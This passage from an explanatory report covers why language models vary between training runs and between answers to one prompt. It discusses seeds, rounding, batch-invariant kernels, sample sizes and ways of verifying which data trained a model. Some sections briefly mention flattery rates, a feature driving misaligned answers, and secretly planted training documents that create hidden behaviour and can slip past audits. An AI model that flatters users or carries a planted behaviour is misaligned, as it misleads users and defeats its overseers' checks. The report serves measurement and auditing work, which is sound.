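The divergence is zero if the models give identical probabilities, and grows as they differ more. Suppose one model gives "blue" and "grey" a probability of 0.5 each, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

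The researchers averaged the divergence over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of English text, using five PolyPythias runs of each size. It went through four phases.

| Training steps | Change in the runs | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost none | Very little: all tokens remained about equally likely |
| 16–256 | Became much more alike | How common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Quickly grew apart | How to use the preceding text |
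| After 2,000 | Slowly became more alike, except for the smallest models | How to make better use of longer passages |

The models got better at predicting text throughout, even while their predictions were becoming less similar. Suppose the true probability of "blue" after some phrase is 0.7. Two models that both give it 0.1 agree with each other but are far from the true value. If one later gives it 0.6 and the other 0.8, both have improved, but they no longer agree.

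In the last phase of training, larger models became alike faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. Runs agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. This makes behaviour harder to predict, because the facts and opinions in an answer depend heavily on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

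### Skills that only some runs learn

A seed can also determine whether a model learns a skill at all. Some of Zhao and colleagues' partly reset copies of a Qwen model learned a multiple-choice format, and others didn't. They also trained small models from scratch, using hundreds of seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

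The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves. They checked this because the scoring might have produced the split. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a small improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size might see a sudden jump in ability or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Anyone fitting a scaling law to a few runs could mistake these effects of chance for effects of size.

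A model's depth still limited what it could learn. Models with a single layer were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but they never learned to do longer ones, however wide the researchers made them.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside models. A model has many attention heads, each of which separately sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. The paper tested ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes on a simple repetition task. The prompt counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, so the next token should be 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to give this answer. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training.

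When a model did learn the task, the probability of the right answer jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Over the same interval, some attention heads went from weighting earlier tokens roughly evenly to using two patterns, one focused on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the checkpoint before it and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint after it. This recovered most of the improvement without further training, which is stronger evidence of a causal role than timing alone.

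Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the initial weights. But the public Pythia runs at these sizes also differ in data order, which could explain some of the differences.

### Why averages can hide these differences

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Every run answers the same 500 correctly and the same 300 incorrectly, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. The average score is 60%, and its standard deviation across runs is only √(200 × 0.25) / 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. Yet any two runs differ on about 100 questions, with only one of them right on each.

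Now suppose all 200 questions depend on one skill, which half of the runs learn. The average score is still 60%, but each run scores either 50% or 70%. The standard deviation is 10 points, because differences on individual questions no longer cancel out.

We would therefore expect a steady average when many unrelated differences affect the answers. That steadiness is little evidence that a behaviour will be stable if it depends on one thing the model may or may not learn. Nobody knows which description fits flattery better. If flattery consists of many separate habits, different runs should flatter at similar rates. If one internal feature largely controls it, as the "toxic persona" feature did for misaligned answers in GPT-4o, the overall rate could depend heavily on the seed.

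How much runs differ also depends on the prompts. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that random variation can be harmless on material like the training data but large on unfamiliar material. A researcher who compares runs only on familiar questions could easily underestimate how differently the models will respond to new users.

### Predicting the range of outcomes

No single-number prediction can remove the error caused by variance between runs, so a researcher may do better to predict the whole distribution of outcomes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to redefine what makes a training example influential.

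A measurement of a model trained on the full dataset varies from run to run, and so does the same measurement of a model trained with one example removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose several ways to compare the two.

| Type of influence | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] − E[Y] | A change in the average outcome |
| Variance increase | Var(Y) − Var(X) | More or less variation between runs |
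| Wasserstein | W₂(X, Y) | Any change in the distribution |

The Wasserstein distance W₂ is the square root of the average squared distance between outcomes before and after the removal, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible.

Half of the invented developer's models agree with a user's false claim in 20% of their answers, and half in 80%. If removing some documents made every model agree in 50% of its answers, the average would stay at 50%, so the mean influence of the documents would be zero. The variance would fall from 0.09 to 0, so the variance increase influence would be −0.09. Every model's rate would move by 0.3, so the Wasserstein influence would be 0.3. An attribution method that predicts only averages would score these documents as unimportant, even though the developer could not get a model that agrees in 80% of its answers without them.

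In a small curve-fitting experiment, removing one data point, x₃₀, shifted the average prediction most. Removing another, x₃₁, shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images of handwritten digits whose removal greatly changed the variance but had little effect on the mean, and confirmed this by retraining.

The method trains several models on the full dataset and, as in MAGIC, uses derivatives taken through each run to estimate the outcome without a given example, which avoids retraining for each one. In a test on data about concrete, the predicted distribution was closer to the results of actual retraining than the distribution from the full-dataset models was.

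These derivatives may fail when runs split into clusters. In the toy model with solutions at 1 and −1, every small positive starting weight leads to 1, so the derivative of the final weight with respect to the starting weight is close to zero. That derivative doesn't show that a slightly negative start leads to −1. The experiments used curves, concrete and digits, so it is also unclear how well the method would work for a language model, where removing a document might change the odds of learning a skill.

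### Influence scores change when the data is reshuffled

Attribution scores from a single run can also depend on chance. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two examples of one class. The same example received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Across several seeds, influence functions, TRAK and a third method all selected inconsistent sets of influential examples.

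The scores may still be right for the run they came from, since an example can have more effect when it comes early in training. But, like MAGIC's scores for arithmetic text, they are a poor guide to what a developer should delete before the next run.

The average effect over many runs isn't always enough for a developer to decide which examples to remove. Panda and colleagues compare two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. Both have an average effect of 0.1 points, but a developer training only one model will usually get a better result by removing the first. A developer training fifty models and keeping the best would do better removing the second, because at least one of the fifty will almost certainly gain the full point.

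Their solution is to define influence by how easily a statistical test could tell from the outcome of training whether an example was in the data. The score, μ, is the distance between the centres of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that are as hard to tell apart as the training outcomes with and without the example. A score of 0 means removing the example makes no detectable difference, and the sign gives the direction of the effect.

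Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE method estimates it in one run by comparing gradients from batches with and without the example at each step. The digits it identified as influential were mostly consistent across seeds. In fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, it reliably found planted examples that steered the model's opinions.

The argument for using a single number assumes that training consists of many nearly identical steps. This assumption fits poorly with the butterfly effect, in which early steps matter far more than later ones. The method may therefore suit fine-tuning, which starts from a more stable network, better than pretraining.

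### Repeating runs at the scale of leading models

None of these experiments repeated the training of a leading model. The largest PolyPythias have 410 million weights. Lovish Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights each on 210 billion tokens, starting from different initial weights. Their checkpoints weren't public, so outsiders couldn't compare how the models behaved. Even these models are small compared with Kimi K3, which has 400 times as many weights.

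The smaller experiments give reasons to expect both more and less agreement in leading models. In the PolyPythias, larger models gave more similar probabilities, and all the larger ones learned the repetition task. But Zhao and colleagues argue that when a skill appears suddenly as models grow, it depends on chance whether a run learns it within a certain range of sizes. If this also holds for leading models, their newest skills could be the hardest to predict.

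Measuring these differences would be expensive. If one training run in ten produced an unwanted behaviour, a researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model, 29 runs would cost about $80 million, at $2.75 million each. Repeating only the fine-tuning would be far cheaper, but it would miss any differences that arise in pretraining.

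## Why does one model give different answers to the same prompt?

A trained model's weights are fixed, so differences between its answers to the same prompt must come from how a computer runs it. Some of the variation comes from random sampling, which is deliberate. The rest is an unintended effect of rounding and can remain even with sampling turned off.

### Sampling and temperature

A model calculates a score z for every possible next token. The program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

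p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over all tokens j.

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer service system that must decide how to handle a refund request. To keep the example short, they treat each of the four possible actions as a single token. The actions have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

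| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With the same scores, the same model would deny the request less than once in 1,000 tries at the lowest of these temperatures and about once in 13 at the highest. A prediction of how often a model will do something is therefore incomplete without the temperature.

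To draw a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and generates a pseudo-random number in that range. At a temperature of 1, any number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", and a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects "escalate the case". The seed determines the pseudo-random numbers, so a second run with the same seed makes the same choices if the probabilities are also the same.

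One different choice can change every step after it. For example, if the system looks up the order, its next step depends on what it finds. If it escalates the case instead, it writes a reason for a human and may never look up the order.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The formula would divide by zero when T is 0, so programs that offer a temperature of zero usually switch to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Even then, the answers often differ because of how computers add numbers.

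A computer keeps only a limited number of digits. If it kept three, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, so the order of addition can change the result:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Adding 0.1 to such a large number leaves it unchanged, so the 0.1 is lost unless the two large numbers cancel first. These examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company also added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

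This can't make answers vary unless the order of addition varies too. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a common explanation, which is that a graphics processor does many calculations at once and the order depends on how it schedules them. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Running the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. When a language model answers a prompt, the order of addition doesn't normally depend on which part of the processor finishes first. It depends on how busy the server is:

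1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, which is faster. A busier server has larger batches.
2. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each of the processor's cores can do a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so a kernel may split one sum between several cores and then add their partial results.
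3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and slightly alters the token scores.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can put the other one ahead.

Suppose a computer that rounds every result to three significant digits has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A single core working from left to right gets 100 after every step, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If two cores share the work, one adds 100 and 0.4 to get 100, and the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8. Adding these results gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

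Yuan and colleagues recorded a model's next-word probabilities on two set-ups, with the same prompt and the same text so far. On the first, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the second, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

Other people's requests can affect an answer in this way even though none of their text enters the model's context for that answer. The same batch gives the same results on the server, but a user can't reproduce the batch because they can't control which other requests are in it.

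### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's place of birth as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Later near-ties must have split the larger group many more times. When the company replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

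The test counted any difference in wording, so the 80 answers may have agreed about Feynman's life. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured whether such differences affect the final answer. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of load: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

| | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
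| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

The Qwen model's wording changed on 60% of problems, but its final answer changed on only 2.5%, and its accuracy stayed almost the same. Without knowing the load on the server, a researcher could safely predict this model's average score, but not its exact text on most problems.

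### What repeatable answers cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones because they forgo some optimizations. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server running an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version, which is 62% longer than usual. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported cutting the extra time to about 34%.

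More recent measurements show that how much deterministic modes slow a model down depends heavily on the workload. Xin and colleagues tested these modes in SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, and found that they took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal settings. The largest slowdowns occurred when servers received requests faster than they could process them.

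Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant by themselves, but the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes, so Detent fixes the choice in advance to suit the expected traffic. It can be much slower if the traffic is different. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took over four times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

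Support for repeatable answers has widened but is still optional. As of November 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that users must switch on. The feature at first worked only on NVIDIA's H- and B-series processors, but it now also works on older NVIDIA processors and some from AMD and Intel. vLLM's list of tested models includes a small OLMo 2 model, so researchers can get repeatable answers from a model whose training data is public. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, also off by default, which can repeat randomly sampled answers if the user supplies the same seed.

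These modes have limits. Large models often run on several processors at once, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that batch-invariant kernels don't prevent differences when the number of processors changes. Xin and colleagues also found that a seeded answer in SGLang stayed the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests where another request used a different method of choosing tokens.

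An outside researcher who uses a company's service can't switch on any of this. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that OpenAI has offered a seed setting but promises only "mostly consistent" results, because its infrastructure can change.

### Precision and hardware

The number of digits a computer keeps also matters. Most developers run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven.

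Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, one for each combination of graphics processor (two types), number of processors (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Two of the models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 | Same, FP32 | Average standard deviation of answer length, BF16 |
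|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

A standard deviation of 9.2 points is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models, but the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Comparing the lengths isn't quite fair, since the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

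On MATH500, over 90% of that model's answers diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The order of addition still changes at higher precision, but the resulting differences are so small that they rarely change which token ranks first. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and under 3.4% of answers diverged.

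### Which probabilities move

Most studies look at the output text. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the token probabilities, which can change without changing the text. They ran test questions 50 times in batches with other, randomly chosen questions, using four models of 8 to 12 billion weights and four types of processor.

Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The scores behind them varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the difference comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, raising one token's score by 0.1 relative to the other's increases its probability from 0.5 to 0.525, but from 0.99 to only 0.991.

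The size of the variation was similar across all four models and all four processors, and across four Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models give less consistent answers because they more often choose between tokens that are almost equally likely, or because they write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. If so, a researcher could estimate from a single run how likely an answer is to change between runs, by counting these close choices. Fu and colleagues haven't yet tested how well such estimates work.

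The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more in larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found that they varied more in smaller ones. Fu and colleagues used one processor and compared repeated runs at the same batch size, while Yuan and colleagues used two or four processors and compared different set-ups.

### Long reasoning and agents

Long answers are more likely to change between runs because every token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 for each token. A 1,000-token answer would then stay the same about 90% of the time, but a 30,000-token chain of reasoning would stay the same only about 5% of the time. Reasoning models may also have more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap between these models' two most probable tokens was often very small.

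Choosing a different token in a long chain of reasoning doesn't always change the result, since two different routes can reach the same answer. Tasks with short answers, where one answer is much more likely than the others, should be affected least. Naming the capital of France is an example.

Differences between runs can have greater consequences for agents, which are systems that use a model to choose a series of actions and carry them out with tools. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query for accounts whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different customers, and every later step builds on the result.

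An agent's behaviour can also vary for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a web page that has changed since the last run or a tool that failed to respond. Fixing the seed and the kernels can't prevent this, so Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording what each tool returned and replaying it when investigating a failure. They explain how small differences could grow but don't measure how often this happens.

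### Should developers remove the variation?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers shouldn't tolerate unexplained differences just because language models are already probabilistic. Repeatable answers make errors easier to find, since an engineer who changes one thing can be sure that it caused any change in the output. They would also help outside researchers check a published example.

Joshi and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a single fixed answer hides most of the range of answers a model could give, each with its own probability. They report that tests based on one deterministic answer underestimate how often a model fails when someone rewords the prompt, and miss rare but dangerous answers that appear only with repeated sampling. They also argue that variation is useful. For example, a program can sample several solutions to a mathematics problem and choose the most common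 result, which is often more accurate than a single attempt.

Greedy decoding can hide behaviour that is common when replies are sampled. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of starting its reply with honest criticism of a bad business plan and a 45% chance of starting with praise. Greedy decoding would produce criticism every time, so a researcher would record a flattery rate of zero. Users sampling at a temperature of 1 would see praise in nearly half of the model's replies.

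This is a good reason not to measure behaviour with greedy decoding alone, but it isn't a strong argument against batch-invariant kernels, which remove only accidental variation. An operator can still sample with many seeds, as SGLang's documentation recommends for varied answers, and then reproduce any answer exactly.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals that people often confuse. Bitwise determinism means that the output is exactly the same every time. Distributional reproducibility means that the possible answers keep the same probabilities, and semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning doesn't. A researcher who predicts from training data how often a model will flatter its users needs only distributional reproducibility. Bitwise determinism matters when the prediction is about the exact words of one answer.

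### How many answers does a researcher need?

Estimating a rate means collecting many answers and counting. If the true rate is p and the researcher collects n independent answers, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The estimate will fall within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. The table shows what this means for a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers.

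| Answers collected | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A hundred answers can show little more than that the behaviour is uncommon. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. Comparing two models takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one flatters in 5% of its answers and another in 7%, a researcher would need about 2,200 answers from each. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

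The formula also helps in judging published results. Yuan and colleagues tested whether rounding affects accuracy when models sample at random. With 16 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups in BF16. With 64 answers to each problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points. They attribute the variation largely to limited precision. But even without rounding, the average of 480 sampled answers can have a standard error of up to 2.3 points, and the average of 1,920 up to 1.1 points, so ordinary sampling could account for both figures. Their advice to use many samples and report the average with error bars is sound either way.

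The assumption most likely to fail is that the answers are independent. Suppose a model always flatters on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. A researcher who chose ten prompts at random and collected 100 answers to each would have 1,000 answers but only ten independent pieces of information. The standard error would be 6.9 percentage points, instead of the 0.7 expected from 1,000 independent answers. Using 1,000 different prompts once each would require the same number of answers and reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. Repeating one prompt is useful when the question is about that prompt, such as whether a model will always refuse a particular dangerous request.

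## Would exactly repeatable training make behaviour predictable?

Most of the randomness in training can be reproduced. The seed determines the initial weights and the data order. The rounding differences come from changes in the order of additions, which a developer can fix or record. In principle, a developer could repeat a training run and get exactly the same model. This would let outsiders check which data produced a model and measure the effect of a single document, but it alone wouldn't let anyone predict how the model will behave.

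### What a developer must fix or record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what to record about a training run: each dataset's version and sampling rules, the training code, software library versions, settings such as the learning rate and batch size, the seeds, and the type of processor. Someone with this record could set up the same run again but might still get slightly different weights.

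Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain why the result can still change on another machine and how they prevented this when they trained a language model at the company Gensyn.

| What differs between machines | How Gensyn fixed it |
|---|---|
| Processors split long sums in different ways | Add in one fixed order everywhere |
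| Some processors round once when they multiply and add, others twice | Always round twice |
| Some processors treat numbers very close to zero as zero | Treat them as zero everywhere |
| The same seed gives different pseudo-random numbers | Calculate each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| The order of the data depends on the number of processors | Define one sequence for the whole run, then share it out |

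*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deals with addition differently, by keeping enough digits to avoid rounding, so that every order gives the same total. The system is for MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about four bits. Such short numbers have short products, which can often be added without rounding. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, over 99% of the results of its matrix multiplications needed no rounding along the way. CertiSum checks where rounding might occur and uses slower, exact arithmetic there.

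Short number formats make training cheaper but also more sensitive to how the developer divides the work among processors. Splitting the Qwen model across four processors instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens in MXFP4 as in BF16.

### Who has done it, and at what cost

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels for training and running its models. In ordinary training, many cores may add to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of addition changes from run to run. DeepSeek gives each core its own subtotal and then adds the subtotals in a fixed order. The company wanted repeatable training mainly to find faults in its hardware and software and to trace the causes of sudden jumps in the loss. It describes the slowdown as minimal.

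In *DASH* (2026), the results of ten runs of the same gradient calculation differed by about 0.0001 with ordinary kernels and not at all with deterministic ones. Even differences this small can grow during training and lead to different models.

The extra training time needed for exact repeatability depends partly on how much is allowed to change between runs. According to Rhyner and colleagues, repeatability on an identical set-up adds only about 2% to training time in the training system Megatron Core. CertiSum gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors and with the work divided in different ways, though the test of exact repetition lasted only 200 steps. It added 12–61% to training time with larger inputs and up to 77% with smaller ones.

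Gensyn's Open-1B is the most complete example of exactly repeatable training. It has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 processors for about a month. Anyone can repeat any training step on an NVIDIA or Apple graphics processor or an ordinary computer processor. Training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as it would have with standard software, which is partly why Open-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as a similar OLMo 2 model. Open-1B's average test score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for the OLMo model.

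*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that repeating training exactly is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit. These projects support that view, at least for pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because one program often generates the answers while another calculates their probabilities, and the two may round numbers differently. SGLang's developers have nevertheless made a version of reinforcement learning fully repeatable.

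### Checking that the disclosed data produced the model

A researcher who searches a published dataset normally trusts the developer's word that the model trained on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that testing the finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out that training used a particular record.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, first set out the problem of proving which data a developer used. In their scheme, the developer gives a trusted verifier the data, code and checkpoints. The verifier then makes four checks:

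1. Recalculate the seed. The developer must derive it from the dataset with a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. This prevents a developer from choosing initial weights or a data order that would make a false dataset appear to lead to the model.
2. Compare each checkpoint's loss on the text the model has supposedly just read with its loss on text it has never read. The model's advantage on the training text should be greatest straight after reading it.
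3. Look for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.
4. Retrain from a checkpoint over any suspicious stretch and compare the results.

The first two checks add about 1.3% to the computation used for training. In experiments with GPT-2, the scheme could detect a record spliced together from two runs, invented checkpoints, and claims to have used data that the developer had skipped. Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test for. Retraining can reveal them, but the verifier has to allow for small differences caused by rounding, and the effect of a few added documents may be no larger. Choi and colleagues say their scheme can't yet detect small additions, including those that plant a hidden behaviour. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance.

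Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the need to allow for differences between processors. They trained in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32 bits after each layer. Two processors nearly always round to the same number, but if one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and the auditor rounds the same way when repeating the training. With this record, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights when training a small image classifier and when fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual.

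If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, the two can compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where the runs first diverged. They start with the middle checkpoint and keep halving the range, so a run with 1,000 checkpoints needs about ten comparisons. This can expose even a small addition to the agreed data, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run. A dishonest trainer could also choose the rounding it records to get a model it prefers, though only among models that the agreed data and recipe could have produced.

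Donaghy and colleagues divide the work among many auditors. They publish a hash for every step of Open-1B's training, and volunteers repeat individual steps and compare the results. One processor of the kind they used would need over three and a half years to repeat the whole run. Suppose auditors check 300 of the 80,957 steps at random. If the developer had secretly altered 1% of the steps, the auditors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the developer had altered only one step, the chance would be 0.4%, so complete protection requires someone to check every step. A single step covers about 4.7 million tokens for most of the run, enough for several hundred planted documents, although the model might later forget documents it saw only once.

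A developer that wants to keep its data private could use the method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). A program runs alongside the training and, after each step, adds a signed log entry with short fingerprints of the weights and data. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. Outsiders can later use the log to check whether a given text was in the training data. The method added at most 19% to the training time for a model with 2 billion weights. However, the practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the logging program, even though it runs on the developer's own computers.

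Cryptographic proofs could avoid such assumptions, but they are still too slow for full training runs. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this slow computation by proving how a finished checkpoint performs on text the auditor chooses, without revealing its weights. This provides useful evidence about behaviour but doesn't establish what the model trained on.

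None of these methods shows whether the disclosed data is harmless. An auditor could verify that a model was trained on certain lists of numbers and still not realise that the lists would make it express a preference for pandas.

### A simple process that is hard to predict

The logistic map is a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into another:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.2, the first step gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the second gives 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. No chance is involved, so everyone who starts from 0.2 and does the arithmetic the same way gets the same sequence. The table compares this sequence with the one that starts from 0.2001.

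| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 |
| 11 | 0.5039 | 0.7484 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 |

A small gap between the two sequences doubles at each step on average, so by step 13 one is close to 0 and the other is near three quarters. Knowing the starting number ten times more precisely would delay this separation by only three or four steps.

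This particular map does have a shortcut. The value after n steps is

sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀),

where x₀ is the starting number. The formula skips the steps in between, but the factor 2ⁿ magnifies any error in x₀, so it can't help someone who knows the start only roughly. Nobody has found a comparable formula for training a language model. The only known way to get the exact result is to carry out every step.

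Repeating the calculation doesn't explain much either. The value at step 13 is so close to 0 because the value at step 12 was close to 1, and that was because the value at step 11 was close to one half. Each of these reasons is correct, but together they only retrace the calculation.

Averages are much easier to predict than individual values. For almost any starting number, about 20% of the values in a long sequence are below 0.1. A researcher could be confident of this without being able to predict whether the value at step 1,000 will be below 0.1.

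### Measuring the effect of one passage

Training a language model may be less sensitive to small changes than the logistic map, and repeatable training lets researchers test this. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models in eight groups of four. The models in each group shared a seed and were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of the four models. The new row contained a short passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. Everything else stayed the same, so any later difference within a group came from that row.

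Fifty steps later, in all eight groups, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect this advantage, though they might have missed a small one. Changing the row moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the seed did, but the loss barrier between models that differed in that row was only 3% as high as between models with different seeds.

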